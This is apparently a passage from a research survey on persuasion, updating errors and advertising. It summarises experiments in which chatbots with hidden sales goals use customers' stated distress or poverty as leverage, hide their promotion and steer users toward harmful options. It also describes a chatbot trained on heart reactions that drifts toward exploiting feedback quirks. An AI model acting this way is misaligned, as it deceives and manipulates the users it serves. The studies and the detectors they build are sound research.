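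These users were language models following instructions, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would reward bad advice. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a system to find and target a weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are in people.

In a study at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart reaction, then used its predictions as one of the rewards for training new versions of the chatbot. In live tests on real users, with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave this reward the most weight received 28% more hearts than the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%.

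The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" four times as often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, because users tend to leave hearts on friendly farewells. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot singled out susceptible users or whether anyone came to believe something false. But the study shows that training on a very sparse signal from real users can change an assistant's behavior in ways that can exploit quirks in how people give feedback.

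### Weaknesses that users disclose

Sometimes a user tells an assistant about her situation, so it doesn't have to infer it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether assistants would use such information against customers when the deploying company gave them a hidden sales goal. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline instructed the assistant to promote the voucher, it cited her tight finances as a reason to take it.

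The researchers ran 540 scenarios on 15 models. For each model, they first recorded which option it recommended on its own, then made the other option the company's goal. They also paired each customer who disclosed a difficulty with one who said the opposite, such as an anxious customer with a calm one. This let them distinguish a general willingness to sell from a tendency to use a customer's difficulty as leverage.

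Fourteen of the models pushed the company's goal, and twelve used customers' distress or money worries to support it. Among the nine open-source models, the goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's stated situation as leverage. The increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones, and 10.4 points larger for customers short of money than for those without money worries. Both gaps widened when the instructions offered the assistant points for success and asked it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

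The models also matched their tactics to the customer's difficulty. They usually offered emotional relief to anxious customers and described a purchase as a saving or an investment to those short of money. But they did not target every disadvantage. The goal increased the models' use of customers' situations by 3.4 points less when customers said they knew little about the subject than when they said they were knowledgeable.

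Not every model behaved this way. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini did promote it, but was less likely to use a customer's finances as leverage if she was short of money.

Jiang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish ordinary sales talk from replies that exploited a customer's disclosure. The best detector was right 83% of the time when it could read both the customer's message and the reply. Detecting whether the company had ordered the push was much harder when the instructions also told the assistant to hide its goal. In those cases, detectors trained only on openly stated goals did little better than chance, but training on several styles of instruction improved them considerably.

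All the customers in this study were fictional, and each conversation consisted of one question and one reply. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the assistants wrote, so the study cannot show whether real customers would have followed the advice. Using someone's distress as an argument also doesn't require an error in how she updates her beliefs. She may agree because she wants the conversation to end, or because she trusts the assistant and doesn't know that it is working towards a goal.

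## When an updating error harms the receiver and when it protects her

A sender who adapts his messages to a receiver's updating error does better than he would by ignoring it, but the receiver does not always do worse. To see whether the judge does worse, we count correct verdicts instead of convictions. In this table, the prior probability of guilt is again 0.3, and the prosecutor knows each judge's error and designs the investigation that is best for him given that error.

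| Judge | Innocent people convicted per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prosecutor | 0 | 70 |
| Bayesian | 30 | 70 |
| Conservative (χ = 0.3) | 21.2 | 78.8 |
| Conservative (χ = 0.7) | 1 | 99 |
| Conservative (χ = 0.75) | 0 | 70 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| Correlation neglect, five copies | 59.1 | 40.9 |

Conservatism improves the judge's verdicts only because the prosecutor adjusts to it. If he used the investigation he designed for a Bayesian, the judge with a χ of 0.3 would acquit everyone and be right in 70 of 100 cases. But he knows that she needs stronger evidence, and he can supply it only by flagging fewer innocent people.

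When the judge convicts all 30 guilty defendants, every further conviction is a mistake, so the prosecutor's gain equals her loss. But at a χ of 0.75 both do badly, because he wins no convictions and she acquits 30 guilty people. An error can also help both sides. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, Abe and his manager both gain when she is slightly conservative, because they have the same payoffs whenever she picks him.

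With the average exponents from the urn experiments, the judge would be right 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of experiment. Typical errors would therefore protect her from a prosecutor who sends one message, but not from one who sends copies of it. With the exponents for signals shown together, she would be right only 58% of the time if she took five copies for independent evidence.

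### A firm and its customers

De Clippel and Zhang also analyse a firm that wants to sell a product whatever it is worth to the customer. Suppose its value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she can get a value of 0.6 by spending her money elsewhere. The product is worth 0.5 on average, so she will not buy it without more information. The firm's best policy is to tell her only whether the value is above a cutoff, set as low as possible while still persuading her to buy when the value is above it.

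For a Bayesian customer, the cutoff is 0.2 because products above it are worth 0.6 on average. She buys 80% of the time and averages 0.6 overall, the same as if she never bought.

Now suppose the customer distrusts the brand. Her estimate is a weighted average of a fixed low value of 0.2 (weight 1/3) and the correct estimate (weight 2/3). To raise her estimate to 0.6, the firm has to send a message that justifies an estimate of 0.8, which only a cutoff of 0.6 achieves. She then buys exactly when she should and ends up with 0.68, the most anyone could get with full information. The firm reveals more because it can't make the sale any other way.

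A customer who likes the brand too much does worse. If she puts a weight of 0.2 on a fixed high value of 0.9, a message that justifies an estimate of 0.525 is enough to make her buy. The firm lowers the cutoff to 0.05, she buys 95% of the time, and she ends up with about 0.53. At a weight of 0.25, the firm could sell to her every time with an uninformative message.

These effects come from the firm's response. In the last column of the next table, a neutral tester replaces the firm and tells each customer the product's exact value.

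| Customer | Average payoff when the firm chooses the message | Average payoff with a neutral tester |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Distrusts the brand | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Likes the brand too much | 0.53 | 0.68 |

With the tester, both errors slightly lower the customer's payoff, since each makes her misjudge products close to her cutoff. (The last figure is just under the Bayesian's 0.68.) With the firm, one error raises her payoff by 0.08 and the other lowers it by 0.07.

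Distrust can go too far. At weights above 1/3, the customer starts to miss products that she should buy. At 1/2, she no longer buys even the best product, so she is back at 0.60, though she never falls below that.

The firm also has to know about the error. If it treated everyone as Bayesian, both biased customers would end up with 0.60, so the distrustful one benefits when the firm learns how she thinks and the overenthusiastic one suffers. Even with a single type of error, the sender's knowledge of it can help or hurt the receiver. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the receiver can do nothing, take a modest action or take a drastic one, and the sender most wants the drastic one. With a χ of 0.8, she gets 1/3 if the sender knows her error and nothing if he thinks she is Bayesian, because his message is then too weak to change her action. With a χ of 2/3, she gets 0.25 if he knows and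 0.30 if he doesn't, because his mistaken message still persuades her to take the modest action and contains stronger evidence than she needed.

The firm commits to its cutoff, but distrust may also help when a sender can't commit. According to *Conservative Updating* (2021), Lee and co-authors found that a conservative receiver may draw more accurate signals from senders whose statements nobody can verify.

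### Why underreaction is safer than overreaction

Pan and colleagues prove that persuasion never leaves a conservative receiver worse off, on average, than silence. Their argument is simple. Suppose a message leads the judge to convict when she would otherwise have acquitted. Acquittal looked better at her prior, and conviction looks better at her new belief. The Bayesian posterior lies further along the line from her prior through her new belief, and the advantage of conviction changes at a constant rate along that line, so conviction looks even better at the correct belief. Her only possible mistake is therefore to keep her default when she should have switched.

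The argument fails when the held belief overshoots the Bayesian posterior. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example that can be restated as an investment with a 50% chance of success. It gains 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so it is worth making only at a belief of 60% or more. A report either rules out success or raises its probability to 56%. A Bayesian declines in both cases. Someone who overreacts to the better report and reaches 62.5% invests and loses almost 2 on average each time, so she would have been better off without the report.

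How large can such losses get? von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, imagine a malevolent opponent who knows how a person updates but not which signal she has seen. He offers her a menu of actions with any payoffs he likes, and she can refuse them all. If her belief always lies between the prior and the Bayesian posterior, no menu can give her an expected loss. If she overreacts to even one signal, he can make her expected loss as large as he wants by raising the stakes. (This needs a technical condition, which any informative test with two possible results meets when there are two states.)

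The judge with base-rate neglect overreacts to a "guilty" result in this sense. People in the experiments by Augenblick and colleagues also overreacted to weak signals, so they were most vulnerable when the evidence was weak.

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that underreaction is common because it is safer. This explanation fits only some of the evidence. People mostly underreact in experiments that state the prior and the signal probabilities, but professional forecasters, households and investors tend to overreact to news.

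Underreaction can also harm the receiver when there are more than two states. Suppose a car has one of three equally likely faults, A, B or C. A warning light always comes on with A, comes on one time in four with B and never comes on with C. When it is on, the correct probabilities are 80% for A and 20% for B. A driver who underinfers, with a β of 0.5, believes they are 67% and 33%. A garage offers her a repair that is worth 1 to her if the fault is B, −0.4 if it is A and −1 if it is C. The repair is a bad deal at her prior and at the correct belief, but a good one at the belief she holds. Her belief is not on the straight line between her prior and the correct belief, so the argument that the judge is protected does not apply to her. Linear conservatism keeps beliefs on that line however many states there are.

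Even linear conservatism protects the receiver less well when the sender persuades her in steps. When the prosecutor retested the defendants his first test had cleared, the share of correct verdicts by the judge with a χ of 0.3 fell from 78.8% to 76.5%.

### More information can make things worse

Pan and colleagues compare some information with none. Another question is whether more information is always better than less. Under the usual definition, from the statistician David Blackwell, one test is more informative than another if adding noise to its results, or merging some of them, could reproduce the other's results. A Bayesian never does worse with the more informative test, whatever she has to decide.

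Whitmeyer shows that more detailed information can leave a conservative person worse off. Suppose an investor with a χ of 0.5 faces the same investment. One test has three equally likely results, which justify beliefs of 0%, 62.5% and 87.5% that the investment will succeed. She should invest after either of the last two. But the middle result moves her belief only to 56%, so she invests only after the best one and earns 4.6 on average. A coarser test merges the two good results into one that justifies a belief of 75%. That result moves her belief to 62.5%, so she invests after it and earns 5 on average. She earns less with the more detailed test because it splits the good result in two, and she wrongly dismisses the weaker one.

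Whitmeyer's theorem covers every updating rule that has a distortion function. Among these, only Bayes' rule guarantees both that more information never hurts and that it strictly helps in at least one decision. A few other rules meet only the first requirement. With two states, someone can follow Bayes' rule but keep their beliefs within fixed limits, such as 10% and 90%. With three or more states, Whitmeyer (2024), an earlier version of the paper, finds that the only other continuous rule is to hold one belief forever, whatever the evidence.

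The payoffs above are calculated with the correct probabilities. A conservative person who calculates them with her own beliefs always sees a gain from more information, so she would ask for the three-result test and never notice that it had made her worse off. This complicates the case for rules that simply require senders to disclose more.

### When the receiver misunderstands her source

Bayes' rule gives the best answer only if the person has the right model of where her evidence comes from. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies someone who uses a wrong model to learn from a long series of observations. No sender adapts to her, so any benefit from an updating error has to come from the updating itself.

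In a story adapted from an example in the literature, a newspaper reader wants to know whether a minister is honest. She thinks that critical stories appear on 10% of days if he is honest and 90% if he is not. In fact he is honest, and the newspaper criticises him two days in three. A Bayesian reader takes each critical story as strong evidence against him and becomes certain that he is dishonest. A conservative reader who gives less and less weight to each new story ends up believing there is a 7/24 (29%) chance that he is honest. That is the belief at which she expects critical stories as often as she sees them, since 7/24 × 10% + 17/24 × 90% = 2/3.

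The conservative reader is still badly wrong, but much less so than the Bayesian. She also responds more gradually to a slanted source. If the newspaper raised the share of critical days from 45% to 55%, the Bayesian would go from certainty that the minister is honest to certainty that he isn't, while the conservative reader's belief that he is honest would fall from 56% to 44%.

The conservatism that protects the reader here would hurt her if her model were roughly right. With critical stories on 90% of days for an honest minister and 10% for a dishonest one, the Bayesian would learn the truth, while the conservative reader's belief would stop at 17/24, or 71%. Bervoets and colleagues show that the conservative reader ends up closer to the truth only when the Bayesian fails to learn it. The protection also depends on the kind of conservatism. Underinference in Grether's rule gives no such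 protection in the long run, because it leads to the same false certainty as Bayes' rule, but more slowly. And if the reader's conservatism stayed constant instead of growing, her belief would never settle.

### The direction of the error

When a sender adapts to the receiver's updating error, whether the error hurts her depends much more on its direction after the message he wants to send than on its size. If her belief ends up closer to the belief he wants than the message justifies, he can get her to act on weaker evidence, which leaves her worse off. If her belief moves less than the message justifies, he has to give her stronger evidence or give up.

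The same updating error can harm one receiver and protect another. Base-rate neglect pulls the prior towards 50%, which helped the prosecutor because the judge started at 30%. But it protects a buyer who is 60% sure a product works and will buy at 80%. With an α of 0.5, she gives too little weight to what she already knew in the product's favour, so the seller needs a message that justifies a belief of 83%.

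The sender's aim matters just as much. Suppose the customer who distrusts the brand has an alternative worth only 0.4, so she would buy the product if nobody told her anything, and a rival firm wants to stop her. An empty message is enough, because it lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 and leaves her willing to switch. She ends up with 0.4, a fifth less than the 0.5 a Bayesian would get even from the rival's best scheme. The same distrust gave her the best possible outcome when the sender was the brand's owner.

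When the sender's interests partly match the receiver's, it is harder to tell whether an error harms or protects the receiver. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, describe a company that cares only whether a project is profitable and hires a consultant who cares only whether it is sustainable. Sustainable projects are more likely than others to be profitable, but the company treats the two qualities as unrelated. Its prior is wrong, though it updates correctly. Because it underestimates how often the consultant's interests match its own, she has to make her recommendation to continue a more reliable sign that the project is profitable. The company makes the right choice 75.8% of the time, compared with 70% if it had understood the link, and the consultant gets her way less often. Senkov and Kerman prove that the company gains from this mistake only when the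 mistake makes agreement with the consultant look rarer than it is. If sustainable projects were less likely than others to be profitable, treating the two qualities as unrelated would make agreement look more common than it is, and the company could end up worse off.

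## Advertising and shopping assistants

The firm in the previous section could choose only how much to reveal about its product. Real sellers also borrow associations from other products, reinterpret facts that buyers already know, and avoid mentioning extra charges. Economists have modelled all of these methods, and each relies on a different updating error.

### Borrowed associations

Alberto-Culver once advertised a shampoo with the slogan "We put silk in a bottle". The shampoo contained silk, but a company spokesman admitted that silk does nothing for hair. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008) discuss the campaign in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*. In their model, people sort situations into categories and interpret a message the same way throughout a category. Silk makes a scarf smooth, so a shopper who puts scarves and hair in one category expects silk to make her hair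 smooth too. The paper calls this transference.

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that a new shampoo will make her hair smoother. The word "silk" has a likelihood ratio of 4 as evidence that a scarf is smooth, but a ratio of 1 as evidence that a shampoo will smooth her hair, so it should leave her belief at 30%. If she applies the scarf's ratio to the shampoo, her belief rises to 63%.

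Overinference can't explain this jump, because raising a likelihood ratio of 1 to any power leaves it at 1. Transference replaces the ratio with one from another situation. No distortion function can describe transference, because "silk" and "nylon" are equally uninformative about a shampoo but would move her belief by different amounts. To choose a slogan, the seller needs to know what buyers associate with each word.

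Mullainathan and colleagues also apply the model to mutual funds, which advertise their past returns. A good record is strong evidence about a plumber but much weaker evidence about a fund. An investor who judges both the same way will trust the fund too much.

### New explanations for known facts

A fund with a poor record can still attract investors if its adviser explains the record convincingly. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Schwartzstein and Sunderam study a persuader who offers only a new interpretation of facts the receiver already knows. The receiver adopts it if it makes those facts more probable than her own interpretation does.

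Suppose a fund trailed the market for four years and then beat it for two. A skilled fund beats the market in 70% of years and an unskilled one in 50%. The investor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that this fund is skilled, and she assumes its skill never changes. The adviser tells her that a new team took over after the fourth year, and that the old team was unskilled.

| | Her own interpretation | The adviser's story |
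|---|---|---|
| Probability of this record if the fund is skilled now | 0.40% | 3.06% |
| Probability of this record if it is not | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| Overall probability of the record | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Belief that the fund is skilled now | 9.8% | 45.7% |

The adviser's story makes the record more probable, so she adopts it, and her belief rises from 9.8% to 45.7%. Her mistake is ignoring how plausible the story was before she saw the record. If she had no independent evidence of a change of team and had given it a 5% chance beforehand, her belief would have risen only to 13% under Bayes' rule.

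Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that such a story cannot raise belief in a claim above the prior divided by the probability that the receiver's own interpretation gave to the facts. With a prior of 30%, belief can rise to at most 60% if that probability was 50%, and there is no limit if it was 30% or less. A persuader can therefore raise belief further when the record is long and messy than when the facts are unsurprising.

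Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily lead the receiver to the truth. Each rival has to offer a story that fits the facts better than the previous one, and the better a story fits, the less it can move her from her prior. A story that makes this exact record inevitable, whether or not the fund is skilled, fits perfectly and returns her belief to the prior of 30%. That is better than 45.7%, but she has learned nothing from a record that should have lowered her belief to 9.8%.

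The paper also finds that a persuader with several receivers does better if he can tell each of them a different story in private. Unlike a television advert, a chatbot can do this by explaining the same fund differently to each customer.

### Prices that buyers do not infer

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why hidden charges persist, using examples such as hotel extras and printer ink.

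Suppose it costs any hotel $100 to provide a room with a parking space. The hotels charge $50 for parking but don't mention the fee when guests book. Sixty percent of guests don't think about parking until they arrive, and they pay the fee. The others expect a fee and spend $10 to leave their cars elsewhere. Parking therefore brings in an average of $30 per guest, and competition pushes the price of a room down to $70.

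Now an honest hotel opens. It charges $100 with free parking, and its adverts warn guests about the fees at other hotels.

| Guest | Room | Parking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the fee, at an ordinary hotel | $70 | $50 | $120 |
| Aware of the fee, at an ordinary hotel | $70 | $10 | $80 |
| Any guest at the honest hotel | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Guests who already knew about the fee stay where they are, because they pay $80 there and would pay $100 at the honest hotel. The unaware guests would save $20 by moving to the honest hotel. But once they learn about the fee from its adverts, they can save $40 by staying at an ordinary hotel and parking elsewhere. The honest hotel therefore pays for the adverts and gets no customers. The ordinary hotels have no reason to publicise the fee either, since they would lose the income from it.

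This result holds as long as avoiding the fee costs less than the discount, which equals the fee times the share of guests who are unaware of it. Here avoiding the fee costs $10 and the discount is $30. The hotels make no profit overall. Unaware guests pay $20 more than the room costs the hotel, and that money subsidises the guests who know about the fee.

The unaware guests wrongly treat a hotel's silence about parking fees as no evidence. A hotel with free parking would probably say so, so a Bayesian would treat silence as evidence of a fee, just as the shoe shopper should learn something from a missing badge. This is exploitation, because the error leads a guest to pay $120 when she could have paid $80.

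An assistant that checked every fee for its users could change the outcome. If fewer than 20% of guests overlooked the fee, the room price would rise above $90, and the honest hotel would become the cheapest choice even for guests who knew how to avoid the fee. But an assistant that earned a share of the fee would have a reason not to mention it.

### Review summaries written by AI

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which language models summarized product reviews and changed the reviews' sentiment in 26.5% of cases. The researchers then picked products whose summaries had changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive, and gave 70 people either the summaries or the original reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the reviews.

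The university describes this result as buyers being 32% more likely to purchase, but the gap was 32 percentage points, which made them 62% more likely in relative terms. Because the researchers chose extreme examples, the effect of a typical summary is probably much smaller. Participants also spent none of their own money on the products.

This study did not measure an updating error. Its participants may have trusted the summaries, like the judge who applies Bayes' rule to the wrong investigation. To detect an error, the researchers would have had to tell participants how often summaries distort reviews and check whether they discounted the summaries enough. The models had no sales goal, so the study shows that a summary can change buying decisions even when nobody intends it to.

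### Assistants with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave an assistant such a goal. They randomly assigned 233 participants to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three versions of GPT-4o. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. In one financial scenario, participants chose a fitness tracker. One harmful option, similar to the hotel's parking fee, was a tracker with a low purchase price but a subscription that eventually took the total cost over the buyer's budget. The emotional scenarios covered problems such as a conflict with a friend, and their harmful options included self-blame.

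Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version of the assistant tried to help them. A manipulative version earned points for steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third version had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
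|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the financial decisions, including 35.8% for the neutral assistant, but the gap is large either way. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who used the simpler version and 29% of those who used the version with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

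Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm, since the list of tactics did not increase the harm. However, the version without the list was also given each participant's personality traits and instructed to consider the weaknesses that went with them.

The paper describes manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases, but the researchers assumed these biases rather than measuring them. They recorded how participants rated the options but did not work out what participants should have believed after each message. Here too, participants may simply have trusted their source. The researchers did look for traits that made people more susceptible. Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices, but the links with unemployment and with trust in AI were too weak to rule out chance.

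A larger experiment, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), measured beliefs directly. Its 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question to ask GPT-4o, on a topic such as money, health or relationships. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a statement related to the assistant's hidden goal. Some goals were harmful, such as steering people towards sponsored options, extracting private details or making them emotionally dependent. Each harmful goal had a prosocial counterpart, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. Some assistants also received a profile of the user.

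The next table shows the average change in belief, in points. For assistants with a hidden goal, a positive number means that beliefs moved towards that goal.

| Assistant's hidden goal | Without a user profile | With a user profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Harmful goals moved beliefs by about 10 points, while prosocial goals had no clear effect. One possible reason is that many people already agreed with the prosocial statements, so they had little room to move. If so, the difference comes from people's starting beliefs, not from harmful advice being more persuasive. The paper reports an average of 5.8 points across the four groups with a hidden goal, compared with 1.4 for the others, but the separate averages for those four groups imply about 4.3.

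User profiles made no significant difference, and they also did little to help language models predict how far each person's belief would move. Four models read the conversations, and their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding demographic details and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four. A seller may therefore learn more about how a particular customer updates her beliefs from her replies than from her profile.

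Like the trial by Sabour and colleagues, this experiment rests on the assumption that manipulation exploits weaknesses, and it did not measure an updating error. A shift of 10 points could be larger or smaller than the assistant's arguments justified, and there was no Bayesian posterior to compare it with. Both experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so they may not show how persuasive current assistants are.

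### Adverts inside chatbots

Companies now sell adverts alongside AI answers on a large scale. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) on desktop computers in May 2025 and had added eleven countries by December. OpenAI launched adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

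The number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, as The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the adverts in 89 countries and the chatbot's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. (The Information gives 83 countries.)

Not all of those people see adverts. When the test began in the United States, it covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to the trade site BestMediaInfo. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

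OpenAI states that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it labels them as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that one system writes the answer and another selects the advert. But a language model reads the conversation and nominates suitable adverts, and BestMediaInfo reports that the selection also uses past chats and responses to adverts. A user who mentions a worry can therefore see an advert related to it even if the answer is unbiased.

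Newer formats bring adverts closer to the conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an advert chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. In October, Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reported a test of adverts that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request.

### Whether users notice

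An experiment with 2,012 e-book readers suggests that keeping adverts out of a chatbot's answers matters a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants were each asked to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored. In some groups, the search engine or chatbot only listed these books first. In others, the chatbot promoted them, and in one of those groups it was also instructed to hide that it was doing so.

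Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
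| Chatbot, active promotion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, concealed promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Giving the chatbot a sales goal had a large effect, which labelling the sponsored books reduced only slightly. ChatGPT's separate adverts resemble the second row more than the third. A sponsored agent could be closer to the third, although its users know that a business is paying for it.

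The chatbots rarely made things up. They praised the sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and described them at greater length, while adding warnings to the alternatives or describing them flatly. This treatment of the alternatives was a better predictor of readers choosing a sponsored book than praise was. The study did not vary the tactics separately, so this is only a correlation, but it is consistent with selection neglect, in which a reader who doesn't ask what the chatbot left out concludes that the other books have less to offer.

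The sponsored books were chosen at random, so sponsorship had nothing to do with how well a book suited the reader. Someone who knew this and discounted the sales talk would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, which provides a useful benchmark. Most participants did not know it, so their choices show how much the chatbots influenced them, but not whether they made an error in updating their beliefs.

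It is also unclear whether the steering left them worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, those whom the chatbot had steered were about as likely to keep the book as the others. After learning which books were sponsored, a net 5% or so of participants in the groups with active promotion switched from keeping the book to taking the money. A cheap novel is a weak test of harm, because a reader can enjoy many different books. People would more easily recognise that they were worse off with an unsuitable loan.

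In a 2025 experiment cited by *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge adverts inside chatbot answers, users also often failed to recognise personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies. They sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed adverts.

Users may be able to protect themselves by asking for a table. In an earlier test of 23 leading models, most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative when their instructions gently encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* follows up that test and finds that, in twelve models, a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendation. A table shows the prices side by side, so it is harder to obscure the cheaper flight with a dull description. But users have to suspect that something is missing before they think to ask for one.

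## Recommendation and ranking: influence by choosing what is seen

The chatbots that promoted sponsored books wrote their own sales pitches, whereas a social media feed or a page of reviews mostly contains what other people have written. The platform influences users by choosing which few of many thousands of items each user sees, and this selection can create a false impression even when every item is true.

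A feed fits the standard model if we treat a screen of items as one signal and the ranking rule as the signalling scheme. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (2021) describes a platform that knows how good a new channel's content is and decides whether to recommend it. The platform may want people to consume more, while they want good content. *No-Regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (2022) models short-video apps in a similar way, with users who apply Bayes' rule to a scheme the platform has committed to. Real users rarely know the ranking rule, and some would not take it into account even if they did.

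### Five good reviews of a bad product

Suppose again that 70% of a good product's reviews are positive, compared with 40% of a bad product's, and that a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad product has 200 reviews, about 80 of them positive. The shop's page has room for five reviews, and the ranking fills it with positive ones.

A reader with selection neglect multiplies her odds by 1.75 for each of the five, or by 16.4 in total, and becomes 94% sure that the product is good. A reader who knows that the page shows only positive reviews stays at 50%, because a good product and a bad one would both have had five to show. (With only ten reviews in total, a full page would be real evidence and should take her to 72%.)

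If a shopper buys only when she is 90% sure, a seller can sell to her at most 56% of the time if she is a Bayesian who knows his scheme, but he sells every time if she neglects selection.

Many readers probably fall in between. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the shop shows only positive reviews and a 90% chance that it picks reviews at random.

| Positive reviews shown | Reader with selection neglect | Reader with a 10% suspicion | Reader who knows the rule |
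|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 61% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 72% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 70% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 56% | 50% |

Ten randomly chosen reviews of even a good product would all be positive only 3% of the time, so a page of ten positive reviews makes the suspicious reader think the shop is hiding negative ones. A shop that expects such readers should include a negative review. If she sees four positive reviews and one negative, she puts the probability that the product is good at 82%, because the negative review rules out her suspicion that the shop is hiding bad ones.

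Reaching 94% is an updating error only if the reader knows how the shop selects its reviews.

### A ranker that only counts clicks

This can happen without anyone at the shop planning it. Suppose the shop's software first fills the five places at random, records how often visitors click through to the checkout, and gradually favours the reviews that lead to more clicks. If visitors have selection neglect and click with a probability equal to their belief, random pages for the bad product produce 33 clicks per 100 visitors, and pages with five positive reviews produce 94. Software that compares click counts will therefore settle on the positive reviews. It only needs to predict the number of clicks for each page, without estimating the product's quality or what anyone believes.

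Large platforms rank posts on the same principle. X published its feed algorithm in January 2026. According to X, as reported by PPC Land, a model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. Such a model may come to track a user's opinions if they help predict her behaviour, but the score does not reward changing them.

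A sender who wanted users to hold a particular belief would accept fewer clicks to move them toward it. The software favours no particular belief, and it would drop a selection that changed minds without producing clicks. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study which found that X's feed favours posts that clash with users' values, possibly because users reply to argue with them. Someone who wanted to convert those users would be unlikely to choose posts that provoke them.

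The shopper who buys the bad product loses as much as if someone had deliberately misled her. But an auditor would find no instruction to mislead in the software, so to detect the problem he would have to compare the reviews shown on the page with all 200 reviews.

Maximising attention can also lead to strong beliefs in users who make no errors. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) studies a platform whose only goal is to maximise the attention a Bayesian user gives it before she makes a decision. In the paper's example, she chooses between two options that are equally likely to be right, gaining 1 if she chooses correctly and losing 1 if she doesn't. Each unit of time on the feed lowers her utility by 2. She can absorb only so much information at once, so the feed can offer useful items often or make them very informative, but not both.

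| | Feed she would choose | Feed that keeps her longer |
|---|---|---|
| How sure she is when she decides | 73% | 92% |
| Average time on the feed | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Average gain after the cost of her time | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The second feed consists mostly of irrelevant items, with an occasional very informative one. She stays because waiting is still slightly better than guessing. Hébert and Zhong prove that the platform's best scheme removes even this small gain, leaving her no better off than if she had decided immediately without any information. The proof assumes that the platform knows her preferences perfectly and can show her any information it likes. Her beliefs become more extreme than if she had designed the feed herself, but they are correct given what she saw. Strong opinions among heavy users therefore do not by themselves show that a feed has misled them.

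### How responses train the next selection

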